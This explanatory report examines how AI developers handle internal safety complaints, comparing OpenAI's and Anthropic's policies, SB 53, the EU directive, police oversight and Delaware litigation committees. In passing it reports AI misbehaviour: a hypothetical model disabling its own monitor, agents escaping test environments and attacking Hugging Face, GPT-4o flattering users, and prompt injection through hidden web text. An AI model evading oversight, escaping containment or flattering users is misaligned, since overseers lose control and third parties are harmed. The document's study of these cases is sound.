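# When an AI Developer Can Credibly Investigate Safety Complaints About Its Own Systems

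## Safety complaints and the problem of investigating oneself

A safety complaint is an allegation that an AI system is dangerous, or that its developer broke a safety rule or misreported a safety fact. Employees, customers and outside researchers all make such complaints. The developer, the company that trained the system, is usually the first to look into them and often the only one able to. A self-investigation is an inquiry that an organisation runs or controls into its own conduct or product. Police departments and corporate boards have conducted self-investigations for decades, and scholars have tallied the outcomes, but AI developers have a much shorter record.

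In a hypothetical case, an engineer tests whether a new model will switch off the software that monitors it, and it does so in 12 of 200 runs. Six weeks later the company releases the model with a safety report that covers every test in the series except this one. The engineer writes to the compliance team that someone left out a bad result and that the public now has a false picture of the model.

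The engineer is the complainant. The subject of the complaint is the manager who edited the report, though it could as easily be a whole team or the company. A decision-maker, who might be an executive or a committee of the board, must then decide whether the complaint is right and what to do about it. These roles are formally separate, but the manager may report to the executive who approved the release, and that executive may also read the compliance team's conclusions.

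Real complaints, too, often begin inside the company. AIWI, a group that supports people who report concerns from inside AI companies, has published 22 cases, six of them with named insiders. In most of the six, the insiders raised their concerns internally first, and in most they later went to regulators or the press. Their concerns were about either unsafe products or suppressed knowledge of risks, and the engineer's complaint is of the second type. The collection cannot show how often internal channels work, because it leaves out complaints that companies resolve quietly and well.

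### Three kinds of complaint

The engineer's letter could make several kinds of complaint. The engineer may be alleging that the manager knew what the result meant and hid it. That is a misconduct complaint, which alleges that someone broke a rule or lied. Or the engineer may accept that the manager honestly thought the test too unreliable to publish, but think that this was a mistake, as was releasing the model at all. That is a judgment complaint. If, a month after release, the model switches off a customer's monitoring and deletes the customer's files, someone will make a harm complaint. One letter can include all three kinds, and one complaint may be justified when another is not, since a manager may lie about a model that turns out to be safe.

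To investigate a misconduct complaint, an investigator has to find out who saw the result, who cut it from the draft, and what they believed when they did so. The evidence comes from drafts, messages and interviews, and the investigator compares it with a rule. One such rule is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which appears in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Under the Act, a large developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results when it releases a new frontier model, and it may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The ban exempts statements that were reasonable and in good faith, so the investigator has to establish what the manager believed and whether that belief was reasonable, as well as what the manager did.

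Investigating a judgment complaint means assessing whether a decision was sound, given what people knew when they made it. There may be no lie or broken rule to find. The work needs people who can weigh technical evidence, and they will sometimes disagree. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) makes a similar distinction between misconduct and "AI Safety Concerns". For misconduct, an investigator collects documents, interviews those involved and tries to determine whether a violation occurred. For safety concerns, compliance staff and technical experts check whether the right people are making, or have made, the decision with sufficient information. OpenAI says that this is not a formal investigation and that such concerns "can be subject to good faith disagreements".

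A procedural review, which checks who made a decision and what information they had, can leave the decision itself unexamined. That limit makes some sense, since few people would want a compliance officer to overrule researchers on a question of machine learning. But it can also leave a safety complaint unresolved. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), two employees e-mailed top executives about inadequate security around the company's models. The executives replied that tests had to move as fast as possible to keep releases on schedule. Months later, OpenAI's models escaped their test environments and attacked other organisations. Because the right people had apparently seen the warning, a purely procedural review might well have closed the matter.

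It is also hard to tell misconduct from a safety concern when a complaint first arrives. OpenAI counts intentional violations of its AI safety policies as misconduct, but lists noncompliance with its Preparedness Framework, its rulebook for dangerous capabilities, as a safety concern. The engineer's complaint could be either, depending on the manager's intent, which nobody knows until someone has investigated.

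An investigation of a harm complaint needs to establish what caused the harm, and may not need to assign blame. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, defines an AI incident as an event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads, directly or indirectly, to harm. The harm can be injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) traces incidents through a chain of causes of three types. System factors are choices in training and design, contextual factors are the task, tools and information the agent encountered, and cognitive errors are the agent's own failures to observe, understand or decide correctly. Suppose that hidden text on a web page tricks an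 agent into sending a user's private data to a stranger. The malicious page is a contextual factor and the developer's weak filtering of inputs is a system factor, and each calls for a different repair.

Such an inquiry can matter even if nobody did anything wrong, and the people responsible may not know what caused the problem. In April 2025 an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model excessively flattering. Ezell and colleagues recount that the cause was not obvious even to OpenAI, which concluded that changes that had each looked beneficial may have caused the problem in combination. Interviews alone could not have established this, so someone had to test the model.

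### Why the developer investigates first

The company holds most of what an investigator needs. For a harm complaint, Ezell and colleagues list activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about the agent's tools. Public incident databases depend on voluntary reports and usually lack sensitive data such as an agent's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse training data. Only the developer can grant either. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that companies' terms of service often prohibit safety research, which in effect threatens researchers with bans or legal action if they proceed without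 permission.

Government is not yet equipped to take over these investigations. Regulators can order an evaluation but rarely have the expertise to design one, according to *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026). Arnold and Llerena, two commentators quoted by Common Dreams, want Congress to create a federal body that could compel documents and testimony after serious AI incidents, as the National Transportation Safety Board does after air accidents. California law relies on developers to investigate themselves. It requires a large developer to give staff who work on critical safety risks an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns, and to send each person who uses it a monthly update on the investigation.

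The developer therefore has both the best evidence and the most to lose. Anthropic raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion when it sold shares to the public in November 2026, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). A finding that a company of that size had published a false safety report could lower its share price and reduce the wealth of staff paid partly in shares, possibly including the people running the inquiry. Complainants may also have shares at risk, and AIWI advises insiders to check their equity agreements for clawback provisions, which let a company take shares back.

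Legal liability creates the same incentive. The California penalty is at most $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it, so the fine matters little to a leading developer. Private lawsuits are a bigger worry, because a plaintiff's lawyer would look for a written finding that a manager knowingly hid a test result. The good-faith exemption strengthens the incentive, because the company has a defence if the inquiry concludes that the omission was honest and reasonable, but loses it if the inquiry concludes that the omission was deliberate. This may affect even an honest investigator's findings if the company's lawyers see the draft.

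Loyalty to colleagues is harder to measure. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, cite research on groupthink in close-knit teams, whose members keep doubts to themselves and explain warnings away together. They also describe internal pressure on safety teams to narrow the scope of their work or approve a model early so that a release stays on schedule. They call the result "a structural conflict of interest", and replacing the individuals would not remove it.

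The conflict is worse in some cases than in others. A developer has good reason to look for a fault that customers will soon discover anyway, because fixing it is cheaper before it does damage. The developer has the least reason to be candid when the truth would hurt the company and is likely to stay hidden. The engineer's complaint is close to that extreme, since a missing test result may never come to light unless an insider mentions it.

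### Independence, capture and credibility

Independence is freedom from interests and ties that would give an investigator a reason to favour the subject. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* stresses commercial and contractual ties to developers, but friendship, shared history and the hope of a future job matter too. Capture occurs when a body that exists to check an organisation gradually comes to serve that organisation's interests, and it can happen without bribery. According to the Council on Criminal Justice's *Civilian Oversight*, some civilian boards that oversee police become less effective because members come to see things as officers do after working with them. An investigator who is independent when appointed can therefore still be captured years later.

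A finding is credible to the extent that outsiders have reason to believe it, given what they can see and check, which is different from whether it is accurate. An in-house team may get the engineer's case exactly right but be unable to convince anyone, while an outside reviewer with no stake in the result may be believed but wrong because the company never handed over the decisive file. Brundage and colleagues describe the same problem in safety assessment generally, where company statements draw on inside access but lack credibility, and outsiders without conflicts of interest often lack the access to judge the risk.

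An investigator's incentives matter even when the finding is correct. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an outsider thinks the engineer's complaint is as likely to be true as false. An independent investigator clears the subject in 95 of 100 false complaints and, by mistake, in 20 of 100 true ones. If that investigator clears the manager, the chance that the complaint was true falls from 50% to about 17%. A loyal in-house investigator also clears the subject in 95 of 100 false complaints, but does the same in 80 of 100 true ones, so a clearance lowers the chance only to about 46%. Even if the manager is innocent, an outsider who cannot see the evidence has little reason to change their estimate after the in-house investigator's clearance.

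If the loyal investigator sustains the complaint, meaning they find that the evidence supports it, the chance that it is true rises to 80%. An organisation that finds against itself is more credible than one that clears itself, but only if the finding harms the organisation. Blaming one junior employee can protect everybody else while doing the organisation little harm.

Outside scrutiny can also improve accuracy when nobody has hidden anything. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), outside reviewers report important gaps in Google DeepMind's safety case, a structured argument that one of its models was unable to scheme, meaning to pursue hidden aims against its developer's wishes. They attribute the gaps to the state of the field, not to DeepMind in particular. Outside scrutiny can also correct basic facts. After OpenAI's agents attacked the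 model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI for their *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found roughly 700 attacking agents, where earlier accounts had one or two, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

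### Evidence from boardrooms and police departments

AI cases are too few and too recent to show how self-investigations usually turn out, so the better evidence comes from corporate law. Shareholders who think that directors have wronged a company can bring a derivative suit, a lawsuit on the company's behalf. The board may then appoint a special litigation committee, a few directors whom the suit does not accuse, to investigate and decide whether the company should pursue the claim. The committee's members are therefore judging fellow directors. *An Empirical Study of Special Litigation Committees*, by Krishnan, Davidoff Solomon and Thomas, examined 384 instances from 1990 to 2015 and found a consistent bias towards management. It also found that outcomes favoured management more in states where courts examined the committees' work least.

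Police departments are the other comparison. An internal affairs unit investigates complaints against the department's own officers, and many American cities have added civilian oversight bodies to investigate complaints or review the unit's work. The Council on Criminal Justice counts more than 160 jurisdictions with such bodies. Because these arrangements vary, researchers can compare how insiders and outsiders handle similar complaints, for instance by the share that each sustains. However, the Council finds no rigorous studies of the bodies' impact or of which model works best, and weaker studies have produced conflicting results.

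Neither comparison fits AI closely. A police complaint mostly concerns one officer and one past act, and even then, the Council notes, wrongdoing is hard to prove afterwards because there are no independent witnesses. Many AI complaints concern something that has not happened and may never happen. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that more than two dozen sources said the gap between AI's power and human control is widening dangerously fast. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, quit and argued publicly that AI laboratories should run like nuclear plants. An investigator cannot settle such complaints by establishing what happened. Police evidence therefore applies mainly to misconduct complaints, which may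 even be easier to investigate at an AI developer, because test runs and report drafts leave files, provided that the developer keeps them.

The corporate comparison is limited because directors owe their duties to the corporation and its common stockholders, as Open Casebook's *Fiduciary Duties of Directors* sets out, and not to the public. *Directors' Business Judgment in Terminating Derivative Suits Subject to Judicial Review* describes a committee at Zapata Corporation that gave twelve reasons for dropping lawsuits against the company's directors, including the claims' apparent lack of merit, damage from publicity, the waste of senior managers' time, and employee morale. A committee can legitimately weigh these when deciding whether a lawsuit serves the company, but they are reasons for someone to step aside from investigating whether a safety report concealed a dangerous result.

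A developer could give the engineer's complaint to directors who have never met the manager, but those directors would still not be independent of the company. That is a problem if the complaint is really about the company because its executives wanted the result suppressed. Special litigation committees at least know that a judge may examine their work, whereas no court routinely reviews an AI developer's internal findings. For harm complaints, air-accident investigators are a closer model than corporate boards or internal affairs units, which offer little guidance on finding the cause of a technical failure.

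## Receiving a complaint and deciding what kind it is

Intake is everything that happens between a complaint's arrival and the start of an investigation. Someone at the company acknowledges the complaint, checks for conflicts of interest, decides what kind it is, and assigns it to an investigator or closes it. The label given to a complaint determines which question the company asks about it, and some questions cannot lead to a finding of wrongdoing however bad the facts are.

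### The first few days

The engineer with the missing test result first has to decide whom to tell. Under OpenAI's policy issued on 12 January 2026, staff can report misconduct to a manager, Compliance, HR, Legal, a security investigations team or the Integrity Line, which takes anonymous reports by voice or in writing. OpenAI prefers that staff raise safety concerns in ordinary working discussions, because assessing them takes a lot of context, but anyone uncomfortable with that can go to Compliance or the Integrity Line at any time. These alternatives help the engineer avoid the manager who cut the result, but they help less if the problem lies in Compliance, which manages the line and oversees the review of reported concerns.

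Some companies sort complaints by channel. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* describes an emergency alert system for harmful uses of its services, a forum for suggesting safety improvements, and an anonymous channel for potential violations of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rulebook for dangerous capabilities. The complainant therefore makes the first classification, perhaps without realising it, as when an engineer posts about the missing result on the forum and in effect files a suggestion.

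Anonymous complainants are harder to punish but also harder to question. The Integrity Line lets OpenAI exchange messages with a complainant who stays anonymous, and the company says it cannot access metadata that would identify them. OpenAI's October 2024 policy also prohibited staff from trying to identify an anonymous complainant, but the main text of the 2026 version omits this rule. Software cannot hide a complainant's identity when very few people know the facts. If only four people saw the 12 bad runs, the manager can guess who wrote the letter as soon as an investigator asks about those runs. The investigator can make guessing harder by requesting records of the whole test series. *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), by the law firm Debevoise, advises investigators who know a complainant's name not to share it, because sharing it risks retaliation and a tainted investigation.

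OpenAI aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days. An acknowledgement shows the engineer that somebody has read the letter, and it sets a date from which to measure delay. Delay can also matter legally. Debevoise describes a US Justice Department programme under which a company that reports its own wrongdoing within 120 days of an internal complaint can earn a presumption that prosecutors will not charge it.

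OpenAI warns that it may be unable to pursue a report that is too vague. Debevoise advises companies to take even vague or inflammatory complaints seriously, because one legitimate concern in an otherwise baseless letter can cause trouble if nobody investigates it. This stricter approach suits safety complaints better, because an employee may have seen one alarming chart but not the data behind it, which the company can usually find faster.

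Before assigning a misconduct report, OpenAI confirms that there are no conflicts of interest. Its policy does not specify what counts as a conflict or who checks for one. In the engineer's case, a narrow check would cover whether the investigator works for the manager or is the manager's friend. A wider check would also cover who approved the release and whether the investigator reports to that person.

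### Two routes through OpenAI's policy

OpenAI's next step is classification, and its two categories lead to very different procedures.

| | Misconduct | AI Safety Concern |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Did someone violate a law or company policy? | Are the right people deciding, or did they decide, with sufficient information? |
| Conflict check | Before assignment | None stated |
| Who does the work | Usually Compliance, Employee Relations, Security Legal or Security, often with HR | Compliance, with subject matter experts |
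| Method | Documents and interviews | Expert review, which OpenAI does not consider a formal investigation |
| Timing | Update within 30 days, absent extenuating circumstances | Notice when the review ends, with no stated deadline |
| Possible escalation | The board's Audit Committee | Senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group, or the board's Safety and Security Committee |

Suppose Compliance classifies the engineer's letter as a complaint about misconduct, specifically an intentional violation of an AI safety policy. An investigator with no tie to the manager collects the drafts of the safety report and finds a message in which the manager wrote that the 12 runs would delay the release. The investigator concludes that the manager broke the policy, and the engineer receives an update within 30 days.

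Now suppose Compliance thinks the same letter describes a gap in the launch process, which OpenAI lists as an example of a safety concern. A compliance officer asks a technical expert about the release. The expert explains that the manager had the authority to decide which tests were reliable enough to report, and that a release committee approved the model. The officer concludes that the right people made the decision and tells the engineer that the review is over. Although no one has lied or been lazy, the review has ended without anyone reading the message.

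A more careful reviewer might notice that the release committee never saw the 12 runs and so lacked sufficient information. That reviewer could take the matter to the board's Safety and Security Committee, which might do more good than disciplining one manager. The safety route can catch a hidden result, but only if the reviewer checks what the committee saw instead of accepting a colleague's account. Only on the misconduct route does OpenAI commit to collecting documents and interviewing people.

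The misconduct route has its own weakness near the end, where a manager with a stake in the answer may help decide the outcome. After reaching a conclusion, the investigator discusses it with HR and others who need to know, then reports to "the appropriate manager for alignment on outcome and any disciplinary action". A conflict check on the investigator would not prevent a manager who approved the release from filling that role.

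There is still a good case for two routes. People who build new technology often disagree about what is safe enough, and most of those who turn out to be wrong have broken no rule. If every disagreement led to a misconduct investigation, doubting a colleague's test would amount to accusing the colleague, and many people would keep their doubts to themselves. Misconduct investigations are also slow, and a worry about next week's release needs an answer this week from somebody who understands the model. OpenAI bans retaliation on both routes, so complainants keep that protection even if Compliance classifies their complaint as something milder than misconduct.

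OpenAI asks staff who dislike a decision to consider whether it had good intent, sound reasoning and meaningful debate behind it. If it did, the company says, disagreement alone does not mean that something has gone wrong. This is sensible advice for someone who thinks a colleague made the wrong call, but it is little use to the engineer, who doubts the good intent. Putting the engineer's letter on the safety route assumes that the decision was made with good intent, which is what the letter questions.

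The people who choose the label also have reasons to prefer the safety route. It takes less work and is less likely to produce a written finding that a plaintiff's lawyer could use. The experts Compliance consults may include the people who ran the test or decided to drop it, since few others will understand it. The policy mentions no conflict-of-interest check for these experts and gives the complainant no way to contest the label. Police in Philadelphia have also mislabelled complaints, so the problem is not specific to AI.

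OpenAI made a similar division in 2024, but called the second category concerns about business or policy decisions. The new name fits safety complaints better, but Compliance can still conclude that a concern is about a business or policy decision that the appropriate people have made or are making. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) rates the January version of OpenAI's policy as the most comprehensive among frontier AI companies.

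### What other developers publish

Anthropic has a separate formal channel for reports of noncompliance with its Responsible Scaling Policy, and it published the policy governing them in December 2025. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, then Jared Kaplan, or to Anthropic's president if they concern the officer's own behaviour. The channel therefore mainly handles a kind of allegation that OpenAI would list as a safety concern.

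The officer who receives complaints is also in charge of the rulebook, and so has an interest in finding that the company followed it. Sending complaints about the officer to the president solves this only when the complainant knows the officer was involved. The engineer might name the manager who edited the safety report without knowing who told the manager to do it.

AIWI notes that Anthropic's published policy leaves other legal violations and misconduct to separate policies, which were not public in December 2025. In March 2026 Anthropic posted an update that added reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informally about potential violations. Asking informally should help someone who is unsure whether leaving out a test breaks a rule, but a serious complaint could go no further than that conversation unless the person who answers has a duty to pass it on.

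Outsiders can read much less about the other developers. In December 2025 AIWI counted Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the French developer Mistral as having published no whistleblowing policy, or only fragments of one. Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) gives some detail as of July 2025. Google DeepMind's staff came under the code of conduct of its parent, Alphabet. Meta's code referred to a whistleblowing policy and Meta offered an integrity line, but the policy it had published in full covered harassment. xAI had answered the institute's survey questions about its whistleblowing system.

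The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, scored their whistleblowing policies in November 2025, before Anthropic published its policy and OpenAI revised its own. In the institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025), Google averaged 4.9, OpenAI 4.8, Anthropic 4.7, Meta 2.2 and xAI 1.0. The top three averages are too close to mean much, and they hide large differences on individual criteria. Google and Anthropic each scored 10 for the range of people they protected, while OpenAI scored 3. OpenAI scored 10 for how easily those people could find the policy, while Google scored 2 and Anthropic 0.

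The survey behind Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing policies* (2025) uses a finer classification than OpenAI's. It asks developers whether they cover violations of law, violations of their public safety framework, credible safety concerns that may violate no specific policy, pressure to suppress concerns, and misleading statements about AI capabilities. A company could put one complaint in several of these categories. The engineer's letter might count as an allegation of a framework violation, a misleading statement and pressure to suppress a concern, and an intake officer who recorded all three would have to answer each one.

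Companies do not release the data needed to know how often they mislabel complaints. AIWI's *AI Companies* compares six developers and finds that none publishes outcomes, such as how many reports it received and resolved or how many complainants suffered retaliation. Anthropic has informally shared some information about the use of its channel in a review with METR. Outsiders cannot tell how often OpenAI has sent letters like the engineer's down each route.

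### What California and the European Union require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025), or SB 53, sets a legal minimum for internal channels. It requires large frontier developers to provide one. These are developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

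The anonymous channel is for covered employees, who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, which must threaten death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this materially raises catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. To use the channel, an employee must believe in good faith either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated the Act. The engineer is probably covered, because the job involves testing whether models switch off monitoring. The engineer would find it easier to allege that a safety report was misleading,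 which would violate the Act, than to show that the model poses a catastrophic risk.

The company must update the complainant every month on the status of the investigation and the actions it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must also share the disclosures and its responses with its officers and directors, though it need not share them with an officer or director whom the complaint accuses. This gives the board some chance of noticing if Compliance keeps closing similar complaints.

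The exception for accused officers applies only to the quarterly sharing. The Act does not stop an accused officer's subordinates from running the investigation, and it has no equivalent rule for an accused manager who is not an officer. It does not define an investigation, set a deadline for finishing one, or require a conflict check. A developer could send accurate monthly updates on an investigation that was making no progress.

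SB 53 also complicates OpenAI's classification. Under the Act, a large developer that fails to comply with its own published safety framework faces a civil penalty. If the Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's framework for this purpose, a complaint that OpenAI broke it alleges a violation of law. That would make it a misconduct complaint, but OpenAI lists it as a safety concern, so an intake officer could cite the policy for either label. The Act also requires updates on an "investigation," and it is unclear whether a court would accept a review that OpenAI says is not a formal investigation as meeting that description.

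The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* identifies further gaps. "Covered employee" might include everyone who works on information security, or only a few members of a safety team. The Act's protections exclude contractors, even though developers often hire them to test models. An analysis by the California Legislature lists their removal among the changes to the bill. Employees need only good faith to use the internal channel, but the Act protects them from retaliation only if they had reasonable cause to believe what they reported. Someone could therefore use the channel properly, lose their anonymity and have no claim under the section on retaliation.

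Article 9 of the EU Whistleblower Directive (2019/1937) requires an organisation to designate an impartial person or department to follow up on reports. The organisation must acknowledge a report within seven days, and the designated person or department must follow up diligently, stay in touch with the complainant and give feedback within three months of the acknowledgement. Following up means assessing whether the allegations are accurate and, where relevant, addressing the breach, so checking only that the right people made a decision would probably not be enough.

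OpenAI names Compliance as the impartial function in the European appendix to its policy. A compliance officer may well be impartial between the engineer and the manager, but still works for the company whose safety report is in question. The Directive's protections cover more people than California's, extending to contractors, suppliers, shareholders, former staff and people who help a complainant. They may also cover someone who goes to the press after the company or an authority has failed to act in time, which gives a developer a reason to meet the deadline.

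The Directive still leaves a classification problem. It protects reports about breaches of EU law, which AIWI notes include breaches of the EU's AI Act, but it may not protect a complaint that a lawful release was unwise.

### Evidence from Chicago's affidavit rule

Police records from Chicago show how many complaints can end at intake. From 2004 to 2021, Illinois law required an affidavit, a sworn statement that the allegations were true, before most complaints against an officer could be fully investigated. Without one, investigators could collect records and question witnesses but not interview the accused officer. If they found objective evidence such as video or location data, they could request an override, which let the case proceed without an affidavit if the head of the city's other police-investigating agency approved.

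The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Use of the Affidavit Override in Disciplinary Investigations* (2020) examined cases that began in 2017 and 2018. Investigators closed 62.3% of finalised cases (2,290) for lack of an affidavit. In some of these, evidence already supported the allegation, so investigators could have sought an override. In others, they had not investigated enough to know whether it did. These failures occurred in both the police department's own bureau and the civilian agencies, so giving complaints to civilians was not enough to prevent them.

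Cases that went ahead on an override ended in sustained allegations more often than cases with an affidavit. This is surely partly due to selection, since an override required supporting evidence from the start, but it also shows that a complaint without an affidavit could be strong. Investigators' effort also mattered. The Chicago radio station WLS-AM reported that a mayoral task force found investigators had once sought out affidavits, sometimes by knocking on doors, but had since left the burden on complainants.

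In Chicago's system, investigators could gather almost everything except the accused officer's interview before anyone decided whether the case would go ahead. This would suit an AI developer, whose compliance team could save the drafts, messages and test logs before deciding whether a complaint was about misconduct or safety. Even if the team then chose the wrong label, the evidence would survive for someone else to examine. A city can also move intake out of the police department, as Portland, Oregon, did with an office under its auditor.

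Jordan and Kim (2025), in *Strengthening police oversight*, studied whether opening a full investigation affects anyone besides the complainant by comparing supervising investigators in Chicago. Some supervisors obtained affidavits more often than others, and so opened more full investigations. Complaints were assigned to supervisors in a way that was close to random, so each supervisor should have received complaints about similar officers. If the officers' later behavior differed by supervisor, the supervisor was the likely cause.

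Police officers whose complaints went to supervisors who opened more investigations received fewer new complaints in the first three months. Before a policing scandal, these officers also made more arrests, which suggests that complaints did not fall simply because officers were avoiding the public. After the scandal, the effect on arrests reversed. Jordan and Kim conclude that investigations can improve officers' behaviour in ordinary times but may backfire when oversight is already intense.

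The study does not show whether supervisors classified complaints correctly, and its findings about patrol officers may not apply to researchers at an AI company. It does suggest that opening an investigation can change people's behaviour before there is any finding. At an AI developer, an investigation might lead managers to stop leaving out inconvenient tests. After a public scandal, though, it might lead researchers to run fewer tests that could embarrass the company or to put less in writing. Nobody has measured either effect at an AI developer, but the second would be a reason to set up a routine intake system before a crisis.

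### Complaints that never arrive

No intake procedure can help with a complaint that an employee is afraid to make. According to Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026), Devin Kim, a former engineer at Elon Musk's company xAI, alleges in a lawsuit in California state court that xAI fired him for raising concerns about the safety of its Grok chatbot. He says he repeatedly told supervisors that the company was failing to prioritise safety, and that xAI dismissed him in September 2025, before a planned presentation on safety to its leaders. eWeek's *xAI Fired Engineer Who Raised Grok Safety Concerns, Lawsuit Claims* (2026) reports that the suit also names xAI's parent company, SpaceX.

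Developments Today's *A whistleblower-style case is putting internal AI safety culture under a spotlight*, drawing on reporting by The Guardian, reports that Devin Kim was one of xAI's first hires in 2024 and soon rose to a leadership role. Kim says that Musk expected appropriate safety testing but that company leaders came to see it as a hindrance. xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to requests for comment. No court had tested the claims when the suit became public in June 2026.

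Devin Kim also alleges that xAI's neglect of safety virtually guaranteed that it would commit unlawful acts, from discrimination to the spread of weapons of mass destruction. California law may explain that emphasis. The Institute for Law & AI points out that the state's general whistleblower statute protects employees who report violations of law, but not those who report a danger that breaks no law. SB 53 added protection for reports of catastrophic risk, but it took effect only after Kim left xAI. A complaint that a product is lawful but dangerous can therefore leave the person who makes it with less legal protection and go through a weaker process inside the company.

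Whatever a court decides, colleagues who hear an account like this may reasonably wonder what would happen to them. Many of the current and former insiders AIWI interviewed did not know or understand their company's internal reporting system. Some suspected that a report would be useless or even a trap. One expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". Another said their company automatically told managers when an employee took training on internal whistleblowing. These anonymous accounts come from people who chose to talk to a whistleblower support group, so they do not show how common such fears are.

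Figures from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays awards to people who report securities violations, suggest that the fear has some basis. AIWI cites the agency's finding that about 75% of successful whistleblowers in 2021 had first raised the matter internally. AIWI also reports that 95% of the retaliation cases the agency documented involved people who had reported internally first. The figures describe different groups, so they do not give a precise risk of retaliation. Part of the gap between them is inevitable because a company cannot easily punish someone for a report it does not know about.

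Fear of reporting does the most damage when few people know about a problem. Suppose ten employees have seen a hidden test result, and each independently has a 20% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is about 89%. If fear cuts each person's chance to 5%, that falls to about 40%. With only two witnesses, it falls from 36% to about 10%. These numbers are invented, and real colleagues influence each other, but a small team handling a sensitive test is close to the two-witness case.

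A developer that receives few complaints may have few problems, or its employees may be afraid to report them. AIWI warns against treating a low count as a good sign, citing a 2020 George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed US companies. Companies with more internal reports tended to have fewer and smaller government fines and fewer material lawsuits. This is a correlation, and well-run companies may encourage more reports, but it gives the board of a large AI developer reason to worry if the company reports few or no complaints for the year.

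## Testing whether an investigator is independent

Once Compliance has labelled the engineer's letter, the company has to choose an investigator whom an outsider could believe. OpenAI's policy doesn't define conflicts of interest, but Delaware judges have been working on a definition for more than forty years, largely in disputes over special litigation committees. Their opinions describe personal relationships and donations in unusual detail and consider whether those ties affected independence.

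### Why courts distrust these committees

A company's board normally decides whether the company sues anyone. In *Diep v. Trimaran Pollo Partners, L.L.C.*, Delaware's chief justice, Seitz (2022), compares a lawsuit to other assets that directors manage, such as a fleet of trucks or a factory. A shareholder who thinks directors have harmed the company must therefore ask the board to sue them, or persuade a court that asking would be futile. Asking is futile if at least half the directors have a stake in the matter or lack independence from someone who does.

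If the court agrees, the shareholder controls the lawsuit. The directors' last chance to regain control is a special litigation committee, often made up of new board members.

By the time a board forms such a committee, a judge has usually found reason to doubt that the board can be fair. Judges had found grounds to doubt three of the six directors at Carvana, an online seller of used cars, and five of the nine at El Pollo Loco, a chain of chicken restaurants. That same board then chooses the people who will judge its members. In the published lecture *A Declaration of Independence*, Seitz (2023) gives this as a reason why courts check these committees more strictly than other board committees.

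The job is also socially hard. Strine, then a judge on Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears business disputes, argued in *In re Oracle Corp. Derivative Litigation* (2003) that it is easier to refuse a colleague a favour than to have the company sue that colleague. A small committee bears this pressure alone. Someone investigating the engineer's complaint would face a similar difficulty, since a finding that the manager hid a test result could end the manager's career.

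### The two steps of Zapata

Delaware's test comes from the Delaware Supreme Court's decision in *Zapata Corp. v. Maldonado* (1981). William Maldonado, a shareholder, sued ten of Zapata's officers and directors in 1975. He alleged that they had moved up the exercise date for stock options so that executives could buy before the share price rose, which saved the executives tax and cost the company a tax deduction of the same size. Because every director was a defendant, he did not first ask the board to sue.

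Four years later, four of the defendants had left the board. The remaining directors appointed two new outside directors and formed them into a committee whose decision would bind the company. The committee decided the lawsuits should end. A lower Delaware court held that the company had no power to end them in this way. A federal court in New York, interpreting the same Delaware law, held that the committee could end them as an ordinary business decision.

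The Delaware Supreme Court took a position between the two. A committee may ask a court to end the suit, but the judge has to examine the request first.

In the first step, the company must prove that the committee was independent, acted in good faith, investigated reasonably and had reasonable grounds for its conclusions. Courts normally presume that directors acted properly, but they do not extend that presumption to the committee's members. The company must also meet the standard for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, which requires that there be no real dispute about any fact that matters. A shareholder can therefore defeat the request by raising a genuine factual doubt about a committee member's independence, without having to show that the member was biased.

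McCormick (2024), who heads the Court of Chancery, explains what each requirement involves in *In re Carvana Co. Stockholders Litigation*. Committee members are independent if no substantial reason prevents them from deciding with only the company's best interests in mind. To act in good faith, they must not start with a conclusion in mind. A reasonable investigation covers every legal theory in the complaint and follows up the facts and sources that bear on its central allegations. The committee must also understand the relevant law correctly. The judge does not decide whether the accused directors did anything wrong.

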